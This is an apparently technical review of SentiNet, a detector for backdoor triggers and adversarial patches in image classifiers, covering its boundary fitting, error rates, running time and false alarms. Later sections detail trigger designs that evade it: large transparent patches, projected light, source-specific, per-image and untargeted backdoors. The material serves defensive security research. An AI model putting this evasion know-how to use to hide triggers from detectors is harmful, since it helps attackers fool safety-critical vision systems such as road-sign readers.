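Because the fit uses only the highest points, one unusual clean image can move the boundary a long way. If the highest point in the last interval were at 60 instead of 11, perhaps because the photograph contained a logo with an unusually strong effect on the model, the refitted parabola would pass through about 63 at an AvgConf of 0.93. SentiNet would still catch the sticker, but it would miss a weaker trigger that fools 55 of the 100 images. A defender should look at the highest points individually before fitting the curve. A single calibration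 image containing the trigger could have the same effect, which is another reason to collect these images independently of the model's supplier.

The paper also leaves some doubt about which clean images supply the points. Chou and colleagues write that they calculate the boundary from the held-out images, the same ones they paste regions onto. An image may then have its own region pasted back onto it, which leaves the image unchanged but adds one to the fooled count, a small error. But the caption to their plot mentions 400 data points, and the held-out set had only 100 images. They used 400 clean images to measure false alarms in that experiment. If they fitted the boundary to those same images, the false alarm rate would look better than it should. Lovisotto and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using one set of 100 clean images to fit the boundary and another 100 to paste onto.

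### How far above the curve is too far?

A least-squares curve runs through the middle of the points it is fitted to, so some clean points lie above it. In the example, the clean point at 0.50 is above the curve by 3 fooled images, and the one at 0.90 is above it by 1. SentiNet therefore flags a region only if its point is above the curve by more than a tolerance estimated from the clean images.

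The distance runs from the point to the nearest part of the curve, in whatever direction that is. For a region with AvgConf a and fooled rate r, it is

d = min over t of √( (t − a)² + (f(t) − r)² )

where t moves along the curve. SentiNet finds the minimum with COBYLA, short for Constrained Optimization by Linear Approximation, a general-purpose method that searches for a minimum without needing derivatives. The nearest distance is fairer than the vertical gap where the curve is steep, because there a small error in AvgConf produces a large vertical gap.

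The formula here uses the fooled rate, which runs from 0 to 1 like AvgConf, so the curve becomes f(t) = t² − 2.4t + 1.45. Chou and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the count. Without rescaling, a difference of one fooled image would count as much as the entire range of AvgConf, and the nearest point on a steep curve would almost always be directly to the left or right. On the rescaled plot, the sticker is 0.62 from the curve, while the two clean points above the curve are 0.017 and 0.009 away.

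The paper's prose and pseudocode set the tolerance differently. The prose uses the mean distance of clean examples "lying outside the curve", which must mean above it, since that is where attacks lie. In the example, this mean is 0.013. Algorithm 4 instead adds up the distances of the clean points below the curve, where f(x) > y, and divides the sum by the number of all clean points, including those it left out.

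The inequality in the condition is probably reversed by mistake. The same lines also pass a point's coordinates to COBYLA in reverse order, so the pseudocode may not have been checked closely. Correcting the inequality still doesn't give the mean distance, because the pseudocode divides by the number of all the clean points. The table compares the resulting tolerances in the example. It also shows the verdict on a new harmless region with an AvgConf of 0.80 and a fooled count of 21, which lies above the curve at a distance of 0.031 from it.

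| How the defender sets the tolerance | Tolerance | New harmless region (0.031) | Sticker (0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of the clean points above the curve | 0.013 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Algorithm 4 as printed | 0.050 | Passed | Flagged |
| Algorithm 4 with the inequality reversed | 0.003 | Flagged | Flagged |

The sticker is so far out that the choice doesn't affect its result. But the tolerance varies by a factor of about fifteen, which changes the results for borderline regions and therefore the false alarm rate. The printed version is also hard to justify in principle. Its tolerance grows as the clean points fall further below the curve, so the detector would become more lenient when ordinary images look less like attacks.

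Even the version in the prose gives the defender little control over false alarms, because the mean distance is smaller than some of the distances it averages. In the example, the clean point at 0.50 is 0.017 above the curve, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.013, so SentiNet would flag one of the eight images it was calibrated on. A simpler rule would be to choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 2%, and set the tolerance so that 2% of a large, separate set of clean images exceeds it. The defender would then know roughly what false alarm rate to expect in use.

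The workshop version of *SentiNet* leaves out Algorithm 4 and the curve. It says only that the method trains "a simple two-feature one-class classifier" on clean examples and treats outliers as attacks. Someone working from that version could reasonably use a different boundary, which might change the error rates even if the paste test were the same.

### Calibration without attack examples

A one-class classifier learns from one kind of data, here clean images, and flags whatever doesn't fit. New kinds of trigger therefore don't require a new boundary, as long as they are small and override the model's prediction on most images.

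SentiNet counts only points above the curve as outliers, because a region that fools no images may be unusual but is no threat. It uses these two measurements, and treats the top right corner as dangerous, based on an assumption about what every attack of this kind has to do. Because of this assumption, the defender doesn't need examples of attacks.

The defender can use the clean calibration images to work out how often SentiNet will raise a false alarm, but not how often it will detect a trigger, because those images don't show how far above the curve a real trigger would be. The defender could test the setup by making a few adversarial patches against their own model and seeing where they fall relative to the curve, but this wouldn't show where a backdoor trigger of unknown design would fall.

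The calibration also assumes that the clean images resemble those the system will process. This applies both to the set that supplies the points for the curve and to the set that receives the pasted regions, and a mismatch in either can cause errors.

A defender might calibrate on wide street scenes, where the objects are small, and then install the system at a car park barrier, where vehicles fill the frame. All the calibration points would have a high AvgConf, leaving no data to fit the curve at lower values. If the only clean points were those at 0.70 and 0.90, for instance, a straight line through them would put the boundary at 44 for an AvgConf of 0.35. The sheepdog's head, with a fooled count of 70, would set off an alarm, and so would many ordinary close-ups of vehicles. The opposite mismatch causes missed attacks, because clean images with unusually strong features raise the curve.

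The images that receive the pasted regions can skew both measurements. If they are blurry or badly lit, the model has low confidence on them before anything is pasted. Ordinary regions then override them more easily, which raises the fooled count, and AvgConf is low even for a tiny inert patch. If the defender fits the curve using these same images, the clean points shift too, which cancels part of the distortion. But harmless regions still move up the plot and triggers move left, leaving less room for a boundary between them.

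In some of the original experiments, the held-out images came from a different source than the incoming ones, with mixed results. In the face-recognition experiment, Chou and colleagues used a different collection for each, and SentiNet still raised almost no false alarms. In another experiment, they filmed a banana with and without a printed patch but took the held-out photographs from ImageNet. SentiNet flagged 9.8% of the clean video frames, against 4.8% of clean ImageNet photographs. The mismatch may explain the difference, but the frames all show the same banana, so a single awkward camera angle could account for many of the false alarms. A defender with a fixed camera can avoid the mismatch by collecting both sets from that camera, at different times of day and in different weather, and recalibrating whenever the camera or the model changes.

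## How well did SentiNet work in its authors' own experiments?

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored networks, one for face recognition and one for road signs, and on an ImageNet classifier that nobody had tampered with. It caught nearly every attack on the face-recognition network and nearly every attack inserted into image files for the ImageNet classifier. It did clearly worse on road signs, the experiment closest to the car in their threat model.

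| Attack | Network | Attacks caught | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger on faces | VGG-16 for face recognition | 365 of 368 | 99.2% | Close to 0% |
| Flower on road signs | Poisoned Faster-RCNN | 114 of 134 | 85.1% | 13.1% (19 of 145) |
| Adversarial patch in image files | Untampered VGG-16 for ImageNet | 333 of 338 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch on video | Untampered ImageNet classifier | About 507 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% (about 60 of 610 frames) |

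The experiments date from 2018 to 2020, so they are evidence about the convolutional networks of that period. The attacks in the table were not designed to evade SentiNet. Chou and colleagues separately tested attackers who knew about the defense, and varied the patch size in another experiment.

### The two backdoored networks

The trojaned network was a VGG-16 that recognises people from photographs of their faces. The 368 attacks are those in which the trigger made the network give the attacker's label. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since a trigger that doesn't change the label does no harm. SentiNet missed three of the 368, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 97.6% to 99.7%.

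The setup suited the method. The trigger was always in the bottom right corner and the face is usually in the middle of a portrait, so the trigger probably covered little of the face and the two heatmaps would have been easy to separate. False alarms were also unlikely, because pasting one person's eyes into another person's portrait seldom makes a network classify the portrait as the first person.

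The road-sign experiment used Faster-RCNN, a network that finds objects in a scene and then classifies each one. SentiNet missed 20 of 134 attacks and flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Because these samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 78% to 90% for the detection rate and about 9% to 20% for the false alarm rate. Even the favourable ends of both intervals are worse than the results for faces.

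Chou and colleagues blame coarse heatmaps. Faster-RCNN processes a whole street scene, and a sign fills only part of it. The original backdoor experiment used a version whose last convolutional layer has one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction. A sign 96 pixels wide would span six cells, and a flower one fifth as wide would usually touch a block of two by two. The cut-out region would then have nearly three times the flower's area, and the rest of it would show the sign.

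The small number of classes may also have contributed. When a pasted region causes a network to misclassify a picture, the new label can match the suspect one by chance, which is rare with 1,000 classes but common with three. These chance matches raise the fooled counts of harmless regions, which raises the boundary that a real trigger has to exceed. Repeating the experiment with a finer heatmap and the same three classes would show how much of the problem comes from each cause.

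For physical backdoor triggers, the road-sign result is more informative than the near-perfect result for faces, because a flower is an ordinary object that someone could stick on a sign, and the defence is meant to prevent accidents like a misread stop sign. In the original backdoor experiment, the flower worked on 93.7% of stop signs. If SentiNet catches 85.1% of the successful attacks, about 14% of stop signs with a flower would still be misread without an alarm, down from 93.7% without SentiNet. However, it also raises a false alarm for roughly one clean sign in eight.

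### Adversarial patches in image files

On the untampered VGG-16, SentiNet caught 333 of 338 adversarial patches (98.5%). The 95% confidence interval is about 96.6% to 99.4%, so the data don't show a real difference from the face-recognition result.

The false alarm rate on ImageNet was 4.8%, well above the rate for faces. ImageNet photographs vary more than portraits. Some show a small object in a wide scene, while in others the object fills the frame. Their points are therefore more spread out on the plot of fooled count against AvgConf, and a single curve has to fit them all.

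Chou and colleagues also tested two patches at once, which could cause trouble for the localization stage, depending on which classes the patches target. If both target "toaster", the heatmap for "toaster" should cover both, and SentiNet pastes them together. If one targets "toaster", the other targets "banana", and the image is labeled "toaster", a crop around the "banana" patch would probably get the label "banana", which would make "banana" a proposed class. SentiNet would then subtract the "banana" patch's area from the mask and keep the "toaster" patch.

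In practice, the second patch gave the attacker no advantage. SentiNet caught 368 of 369 attacks (99.7%) according to the paper's text, but the table gives 99.2%, which would be 366 of 369. The two-image difference doesn't change the conclusion.

### The only physical test

For the physical test, Chou and colleagues printed an adversarial patch and filmed it beside a banana. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the 541 frames with the patch and passed 90.2% of the 610 frames without it. Its miss rate was about four times as high as for the same kind of attack in image files, and its false alarm rate was about twice as high.

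Some loss of performance is to be expected because a filmed patch can be tilted, blurred or badly lit, and those defects remain when SentiNet cuts out the region and pastes it onto a clean photograph. A tilted patch may be just strong enough to control the label in its own frame but too weak to do so in most other pictures. The mismatch between the ImageNet photographs and the video frames may explain some of the extra false alarms.

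This test used an adversarial patch on an untampered model. Chou and colleagues added the triggers for both backdoored networks digitally, so they have no result for a backdoor trigger photographed in a real scene. The video makes it plausible that the paste test would detect such a trigger, because the paste test does not depend on why a region controls the label, but the video does not provide a detection rate for photographed triggers.

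A photographed backdoor trigger could be easier or harder to detect than the printed patch. Brown and colleagues optimised their patches over random rotations and scales, which helps a patch keep working after SentiNet cuts it out and pastes it onto another image. A network that learned its trigger from neatly superimposed flowers may respond less reliably to tilted or shaded ones. Such a trigger might work in one photograph but fail on many of the clean images, so SentiNet could miss it. But an attacker who wants a reliable physical backdoor would train the network on varied views of the trigger, which would also make the trigger easier to detect.

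The 1,151 frames also all show the same scene. A few dozen photographs of different objects in different places would be better evidence of how SentiNet performs elsewhere.

### Voting over several frames

Chou and colleagues' remedy for errors on single frames is a majority vote. Suppose the defender tests five frames and raises an alarm if SentiNet flags at least three. If each frame goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability

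P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five wrong frames. For clean frames, p is 0.098 and P is about 0.8%. For frames with the patch, p is 0.063 and P is about 0.2%. A vote over five frames would therefore cut false alarms by a factor of twelve and raise the detection rate to 99.8%.

These figures assume that errors in neighbouring frames are independent, which is unlikely. If the banana looks odd from one angle, it will look almost as odd a thirtieth of a second later. At 30 frames per second, the 60 or so false alarms could all come from a single two-second stretch, and the 34 or so missed frames could come from little more than one second. When a run of errors is longer than the voting window, all five votes are wrong together and P equals p.

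A defender can make errors in different frames less dependent on each other by spacing the frames out. Five frames spread over five seconds of driving show a sign at different distances and angles, while five consecutive frames are almost identical. Spacing helps less with a fixed camera, where an awkward object or a poor angle can persist for hours. To measure how much voting helps, the defender would have to run the vote on separate clips and count the wrong verdicts, because the benefit can't be calculated from the single-frame error rate alone.

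Voting across frames also delays the alarm. Spreading the frames over a longer period makes the verdict more reliable but leaves the car less time to react before it reaches the sign.

### What the headline averages cover

The workshop version of *SentiNet* gives only two averages for these experiments, a true positive rate of 96.22% and a true negative rate of 95.36% (a false alarm rate of 4.64%). Its introduction also reports that SentiNet detects a printed patch "with high reliability", but gives no figure. A reader could easily assume that the averages include this physical test.

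These figures cover only the five digital rows of the results table in the extended version. Two rows come from the face-recognition experiment, one for each inert patch, and both have a detection rate of 99.2%. The other three rates are about 85% for road signs, 98.5% for a single adversarial patch and 99.2% for two adversarial patches. The five rates average 96.2%.

Adding the omitted video as a sixth row changes the averages only slightly, lowering the detection rate to 95.8% and raising the false alarm rate to 5.5%. Counting the face-recognition network twice matters more, because it was the easiest case. If the faces, the road signs and the single patch each count once, the average detection rate is 94.3% and the average false alarm rate is about 6%.

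An average like this doesn't predict how well SentiNet will work on a new system. The detection rates for the two backdoored networks differ by 14 percentage points because of differences in the networks and the pictures. For protecting a road-sign classifier, the road-sign result is a better starting point than the average.

The extended version of *SentiNet* has other reporting errors besides the mismatch for two patches. At one point it uses "false negatives", the term for attacks the detector misses, to describe clean inputs that were wrongly flagged. It also describes the inert patch in the video test as a checkerboard in one place and random noise in another. The choice probably had little effect on the results, but anyone repeating the test would have to guess which one was used.

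In the workshop version of *SentiNet*, Chou and colleagues gave reviewers access to the code and promised to publish it and the datasets after peer review. The code could show which inert patch they used, how they combined several masks, and how they set the tolerance around the boundary.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

If one image in 10,000 carried an adversarial patch and SentiNet performed as it did on ImageNet photographs, it would flag 4.8% of the 9,999 clean images, or about 480. It would catch the one attack with probability 0.985. That works out to about 487 false alarms for every attack caught, so only about 0.2% of alarms would be real.

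With the error rates from the other experiments, the ratio is worse.

| Error rates taken from | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch in image files | 98.5% | 4.8% | 487 |
| Printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% | About 1,050 |
| Flower on road signs | 85.1% | 13.1% | About 1,540 |

Detecting more attacks would hardly reduce the number of false alarms per attack. If SentiNet caught every patch in the first row, there would still be 480. To get down to one false alarm per attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, nearly 500 times lower than the rate on ImageNet.

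The face-recognition experiment used only 400 clean images, too few to show that SentiNet's false alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. Even a detector that flagged none of the 400 could have a false alarm rate of 0.75%, by the usual rule that zero events in n trials are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. At 0.75%, there would still be about 76 false alarms per attack caught. Showing a rate of 0.01% would take at least 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.

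In the ImageNet case, an alarm still raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to about 0.2%, a factor of twenty. That is enough to justify a quick check, such as consulting a map for the expected sign, but not emergency braking. There would be far fewer false alarms per attack caught where attacks are common, for example at an unattended gate that people regularly try to fool. If one input in 100 were an attack, SentiNet would raise about five false alarms for each attack it caught.

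### Running time

Chou and colleagues put the total running time at 2.5 seconds per image, based on measured times for two of the steps and an expected time for the third.

| Step | Measured time | Time in the claimed total |
|---|---|---|
| Selective search | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Forward pass through the network | 2.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 4.9 s | 2.5 s |

Chou and colleagues replaced the measured forward-pass time because they expected a faster graphics card to take between 0.04 and 0.1 seconds. They based this expectation on *cnn-benchmarks*, a public set of timing tests in which jcjohnson ran standard networks on several graphics cards from 2015 to 2017. The tests did not include the K80, the card they used. With VGG-16, the forward pass took 0.042 seconds on a Pascal Titan X and 0.062 seconds on the older Maxwell Titan X, both with Nvidia's cuDNN library.

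Those times are for a batch of 16 images, whereas SentiNet classifies 200 for each mask. At the Pascal Titan X's speed, 200 images take about 0.52 seconds, and the 600 images for three masks take about 1.6 seconds. The total would then be 2.9 seconds for one mask or 4.0 seconds for three, if the other steps took as long as before. Classifying 500 pieces from selective search would add another 1.3 seconds, unless the 2 seconds already include it.

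A smaller network would bring the forward pass close to the claimed 0.1 seconds. jcjohnson measured 0.010 seconds per batch for ResNet-18, or about 0.13 seconds for 200 images. Without a graphics card, the paste test is impractical with a network the size of VGG-16. A machine with two server processors needed 3.1 seconds per batch, or about 39 seconds for 200 images.

Newer graphics cards shorten the forward pass further, but selective search then takes up most of the time. Faster-RCNN already contains a network that proposes regions, which could replace selective search. In a road-sign system that uses Faster-RCNN, the crops might therefore add little time beyond that needed to classify them.

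At 50 km/h, a car travels 35 metres during a 2.5-second check and 68 metres during a 4.9-second one. Running 2.5-second checks back to back, it would complete 1,440 an hour and, at a false alarm rate of 4.8%, get about 69 false alarms. A vote over five frames could reduce that number, but five checks in sequence would take 12.5 seconds, or about 170 metres of travel. Several graphics cards could run the checks in parallel, at a higher cost per vehicle. The delay matters much less at a gate or a door, where a person can wait a few seconds for it to open.

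## Which triggers break the assumption of a small patch that overrides every class?

SentiNet's best results, with detection rates above 98%, came from attacks that suited it in every respect. The trojan trigger and the toaster patch stood out in the heatmap, worked on nearly any picture and always produced the same label. A trigger can lack one of these properties and still have the others.

| Assumption about the trigger | A trigger that breaks it | Effect on the test |
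|---|---|---|
| It is compact | A pattern over a large part of the image | AvgConf falls, as it does for large harmless objects |
| It stands out in the heatmap | A faint change to the whole image | SentiNet cuts out an ordinary object instead |
| The pattern still works on other images | A pattern that fits only one image | The fooled count stays near zero |
| It works on every class | A trigger for one original class | Few clean images change label |
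| It always produces the same label | A trigger that produces many different wrong labels | Labels change but seldom match |

### Large and partly transparent patches

In the ImageNet experiment, SentiNet caught 98.5% of the successful attacks even though the patches covered about 25% of each picture. Chou and colleagues also varied the patch's size and transparency. AvgConf fell as the patch grew, and when they made patches larger than 0.35 of the image partly transparent, the points dropped below the boundary while the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time.

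Such a strong attack can pass because the boundary is high for large regions. On the parabola from the earlier example, the boundary is about 91 fooled images at an AvgConf of 0.25 and 8 at 0.93. A trigger that fools 90 of 100 clean images therefore passes if it is large enough to bring AvgConf down to 0.25. Transparency presumably helps the attacker by slightly reducing the number of fooled images without shrinking the mask.

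Large opaque patches seem easier to catch, so size alone may not be enough to evade SentiNet. In *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt SentiNet and tested it on adversarial patches in the bottom right corner of ImageNet pictures. For patches that worked on a wide range of pictures, it caught 99.75% of the successful attacks at a relative size of 0.4.

Chou and colleagues don't say whether 0.35 refers to the patch's area or its width. A square patch 0.35 times as wide as the image covers only 12% of it. Traffic-sign classifiers often receive a crop in which the sign fills the frame. On a sign 75 cm wide, the limit would then be a sticker 26 cm across if the figure refers to width, or 44 cm if it refers to area. Passers-by would see either sticker but might take it for graffiti.

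It is also debatable whether a very large pattern counts as an attack. Brown and colleagues observed that a large enough picture of a real toaster also makes the network output "toaster". SentiNet's two measurements can't distinguish a large trigger from a large toaster, and lowering the boundary would cause false alarms on ordinary close-ups. Chou and colleagues accept that very large objects are hard for SentiNet to detect.

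### Light projected over the whole sign

Lovisotto and colleagues projected light patterns with no compact region onto stop signs. In dim light (120 lux), the patterns stopped both classifiers from recognising the sign in more than 99.9% of video frames. At 600 lux, they did so in 12.8% of frames for one classifier and 69.1% for the other.

SentiNet let through between 93% and 100% of the frames with a projection, depending on the classifier, the light and the inert pattern. It flagged an average of 3.7% across the 20 combinations, less than the 4.8% of clean photographs it flagged in the original ImageNet experiment. Lovisotto and colleagues describe each sample as 100 frames, but percentages such as 93.43% can't come from 100 frames. They fit samples of 191 and 198, and the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

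They attribute the failure to the large area the projection affects. But the projection breaks two other assumptions. They computed it for stop signs, so there is no reason to expect it to work on other signs, and it only had to replace the label "stop" with any other label. Either property could keep the fooled count low even if the projection were small. The experiment is good evidence that a real light pattern can get past the paste test, but it doesn't isolate area as the cause.

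Nobody had tampered with the classifiers tested with these projections, so this is also indirect evidence about backdoors. A backdoor could use a tint across the whole sign as its trigger, which would be just as large as the projections. If the tint worked on every kind of sign, though, it would have a higher fooled count than the projections and might be easier to detect.

### Triggers for one original class

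Backdoor triggers tend to override many classes even when the attacker doesn't try to make them do so. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in classifiers for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. When all the poisoned training images came from one class, the network still gave the target label to 54.6% of images with the trigger across all classes. When they came from ten classes, the figure was 95.8%. The trigger also produced the target label on at least 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class.

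Tang and colleagues conclude that the network learns to link the trigger to the target label largely independently of the rest of the picture. The paste test relies on this behaviour. Even the backdoor from a single class would make the network misclassify about 55 of 100 clean images, far more than a small harmless region normally does.

An attacker can make a backdoor source-specific, so that the trigger is meant to work only on images from one class. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked administrator as the chief executive when he carries the trigger, but still recognises anyone else who carries it. In one of their GTSRB backdoors, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and only 4.7% of images from other classes. The network's accuracy on clean images was 96.5%, the same as with an ordinary backdoor, so measuring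 it would not reveal the attack.

They tested SentiNet against this kind of backdoor with 4,000 GTSRB images, half of them with a trigger. To favour the defender, they supplied the trigger's true location, and for clean images they used the centre of the picture, where the sign usually is. The images with triggers still landed in the bottom right of the plot, mixed with the clean ones. The paste test itself failed, and a better heatmap could not have helped because the defender already had the right region.

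The expected fooled count shows why. Let n be the number of clean images and s the share that belongs to the source class. The trigger converts a fraction p of the source class and a fraction q of the other classes:

E[Fooled] = n · ( s · p + (1 − s) · q )

With 100 clean images spread evenly over 43 classes, s is 1/43. The trigger would fool 2.3 images from the source class and 4.6 from the other 42 classes, about 7 in total. The boundary for a small region in the earlier example was 8, so SentiNet would miss this trigger. About two clean images already belong to the target class and would add to the count, but they would add just as much for a harmless region with the same label.

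Using more clean images doesn't solve the problem because the rate stays the same, with a count of about 69 for 1,000 images. The number of classes matters more. With the same p and q, the expected count out of 100 would be about 14 with ten classes and about 5 with 1,000. A random sample of 100 images from 43 equally common classes also has a roughly 10% chance of including none from the source class.

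### Testing each class separately

The defender could calculate a separate fooled rate for each class of clean images. The trigger would then stand out in the source class, where it would fool 19 or 20 of 20 images. With 20 images per class, GTSRB would require 860 clean images and 1,720 classifications for each mask, including those with the inert patch. A dataset with 1,000 classes would require 40,000 classifications per mask, which would take about 105 seconds at the VGG-16 speed of 0.042 seconds for 16 images. Even with the ordinary test, Li and colleagues measured 7.73 seconds per image for their version of SentiNet.

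False alarms are a more serious obstacle than running time. If a harmless region had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm in each class, independently, it would have a 35% chance of setting off at least one across 43 classes. Keeping that overall chance to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.12% per class. Showing that a rate is that low takes around 2,500 clean test regions with no alarms.

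Some harmless regions would also behave like source-specific triggers. If SentiNet cuts the "8" out of an 80 km/h sign and pastes it over the "3" of a 30 km/h sign, the classifier should label the result "80". The same patch might change the label of nearly every 30 km/h sign but hardly any other sign. The fooled rate for the 30 km/h class would then be as high as a trigger's, so no threshold on that rate could distinguish the "8" from a trigger.

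Tang and colleagues tried a similar remedy on STRIP, a detector that blends the incoming image with clean images and raises an alarm if the predictions remain unusually certain. They told the defender the source class and blended only with images from that class. At a detection rate of 95%, STRIP still raised false alarms on 54.2% of clean GTSRB images. They attribute this to the blending, which destroys some of the features that identify the source class. SentiNet might do better with the same help because pasting a small region leaves most of the clean image intact, but a real defender would not know the source class.

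SentiNet has a way to guess the source class of a source-specific trigger. When such an attack succeeds, the image's true class is the source class, which the class proposals are meant to recover. The defender could therefore paste the region only onto clean images from the two proposed classes, 50 from each. But if the image being tested is clean, the proposed classes often look like the predicted one, such as another speed limit, and harmless regions easily override those classes. Tang and colleagues did not test this variant, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

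### Patches that work on only a few images

Adversarial patches can also work on only some images. Li and colleagues compared patches computed from 1, 4 or 16 images, because a patch computed from more images usually works on more new ones. Their version of SentiNet performed much like the original on the standard patch attack, with a detection rate of 98.1% and a false alarm rate of 4%. The table gives its detection rate for successful attacks with the patch in the bottom right corner.

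| Images used to compute the patch | Relative size 0.2 | Relative size 0.3 | Relative size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 81.3% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 78.4% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 16 | 87.9% | 100% | 99.8% |

Even a patch computed from one image often worked on others, so SentiNet detected 81% of these attacks at size 0.3. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate at size 0.4 to the fall in AvgConf. That fall hardly affects detection of patches computed from 16 images, presumably because they fool the model on nearly every clean image and so remain above the boundary. At size 0.2, fewer than 40% of attacks succeeded, so the detection rates at that size come from only 111 to 151 images each.

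Patterned eyeglasses were much harder for SentiNet to detect. For each of 20 people, Li and colleagues computed glasses that would make a face-recognition network identify that person as someone else. The attack succeeded on 978 of 1,000 images. SentiNet flagged only 7 of those 978 (0.72%), a lower rate than the 2% of clean images it flagged. When SentiNet pasted the glasses onto clean images, almost none changed to the target label.

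The network architecture and target person were the same as in the original trojan experiment, where SentiNet caught 99.2% of the attacks because the trigger worked on almost anyone. The glasses are also physical and cover a small part of the picture, so the large difference in detection rate probably comes from their dependence on the wearer's face.

Li and colleagues' detector, TaintRadar, does not need the trigger to be a universal pattern. It covers the suspicious region in the original image and measures how far the predicted label falls in the ranking of classes. TaintRadar caught 73.4% of the eyeglass attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5.5%. Covering the decisive part of an ordinary face can also change the label, so the method is less reliable on faces than on everyday scenes.

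Chou and colleagues expect that *SentiNet* would need a new decision stage to handle non-universal patches. They suggest looking for anomalies in the outputs of the network's neurons, but did not test the idea.

### Patterns that differ from image to image

The paste test can work even if a backdoor's pattern changes from image to image, because SentiNet examines each incoming image separately. If a backdoor responded to a hundred different stickers, and each sticker worked on any picture, SentiNet could catch all of them.

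SentiNet's test fails when each trigger works only on the image it was made for. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues) describes an attack in which a second network generates a unique trigger for every image, and one image's trigger has no effect on another. Even if the mask captured such a trigger perfectly, pasting it onto clean images would cause almost no misclassifications.

Triggers whose pattern must match each picture are less of a threat on the road than in image files, because the attacker has to know what the picture will contain. An attacker who edits files has each picture in advance, but a camera in a moving car sees the sign from a new angle in every frame, and a printed sticker can't change to match.

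### Triggers in several parts or across the whole image

In the experiment with two adversarial patches, SentiNet's masks covered substantial portions of both 97.4% of the time. This is encouraging for triggers with several parts, but either patch could probably have fooled the network alone, so missing one would have done little harm. If a trigger works only when all its parts are present, the mask must include every part. The 15% threshold could remove a weak part, and pasting the rest onto clean images would then have no effect. Chou and colleagues list separated patches as an open problem.

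The parts of a trigger can also be ordinary objects. Zhang and colleagues' tests of other detectors included composite triggers, which activate the backdoor when a combination of familiar classes appears in one picture. SentiNet's class proposals would probably include those classes, and the subtraction step would remove the objects from the mask. The unreduced mask might still contain them all, but together they could cover so much of the picture that AvgConf would be low.

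A trigger can also cover the whole image, such as a photo filter that shifts all the colours. Localization then has no trigger region to isolate, so SentiNet cuts out whichever ordinary object supports the label. Chou and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming that the attacker can't alter the entire image. This is reasonable for an attacker who can only put up stickers, but one with access to the camera could tint every picture by putting a coloured film over the lens.

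### Backdoors with no fixed target class

Wu and Zhang (2025), in *CUBA*, planted backdoors that produce varying wrong labels. In one version the label can be any class except the true one, and in others the attacker limits it to two or five classes. On GTSRB, the unrestricted version changed the label of 99.94% of images and reduced accuracy on clean images only from 98.69% to 98.36%.

They measure how evenly the wrong labels spread over the H possible classes with a dispersibility score:

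D = 1 − σ, where σ = √( (1/H) · Σ over j of (p(j) − 1/H)² )

Here p(j) is the share of successful attacks that end in class j. A perfectly even spread scores 1. The lowest possible score, when every attack ends in the same class, is 0.7 with 10 classes and about 0.85 with 43. The GTSRB backdoor scored 0.985, so σ is about 0.015 compared with an average share of 0.023, and the spread is still fairly uneven.

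If the labels of different images are independent, two successful attacks end in the same class with probability H · σ² + 1/H, or about 3.3%. If SentiNet could cut out such a trigger and paste it onto 100 clean images, nearly all of them would get a wrong label, but only about 3 would get the same label as the incoming image. The fooled count would be as low as that of a harmless region.

For a compact trigger, the defender could fix this by counting every changed label, as the prose in *SentiNet* describes. The trigger would change nearly all the labels, while an inert patch of the same size would change few. A detector could run both counts on the same pasted images without classifying them again.

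The fix would not help against CUBA itself, because its trigger is a faint change across the whole image that a network generates separately for each picture. Wu and Zhang's evidence against SentiNet is a comparison of heatmaps, which look much alike for a clean image and its backdoored version. This suggests that localization fails, but they report no counts of fooled images, so the effect of scattered labels on the paste test has only been calculated.

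Scattering the labels across classes is also difficult. When Wu and Zhang examined an earlier untargeted backdoor, it sent 890 of 1,000 test images from one class to the same wrong class. They think the network moves each image to the nearest alternative because that is easiest. A compact trigger with this flaw would behave like a targeted one for clean images of that class, so the paste test would still find some matching labels.

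### A 2025 assessment of SentiNet's scope

At the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Zhang and colleagues published a table of the kinds of trigger that each detector can handle. Source-agnostic triggers work on images of any class, and sample-agnostic triggers have the same pattern on every image. These are their entries for five methods that check images:

| Method | Source-agnostic | Source-specific | Sample-agnostic | Sample-specific |
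|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| STRIP | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SCAn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beatrix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TED | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tang and colleagues designed the SCAn detector in response to source-specific backdoors. SCAn, Beatrix and TED examine the network's internal representations of an image instead of pasting parts of it onto other images. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods like SentiNet and STRIP need a strong link between the trigger and the target class, and that source-specific and sample-specific backdoors weaken this link.

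The table's entries for SentiNet are a judgement, because it was not among the seven methods tested for comparison. STRIP was one of the seven, and its results fit the table. On GTSRB networks with a patch trigger, STRIP identified 96.6% of those with a source-agnostic backdoor and 1.4% of those with a source-specific one. It identified none of the networks with a sample-specific backdoor that had a single target class. These percentages don't predict SentiNet's detection rates, because they count networks instead of images and because STRIP blends whole images.

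The table also overstates SentiNet's coverage in one respect. A photo filter is source-agnostic and sample-agnostic, since the attacker can apply the same filter to any picture, but it has no region that SentiNet could cut out. STRIP doesn't need such a region, and it identified 96.2% of the GTSRB networks with a source-agnostic filter backdoor.

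## Can an attacker who knows the defence hide the trigger from it?

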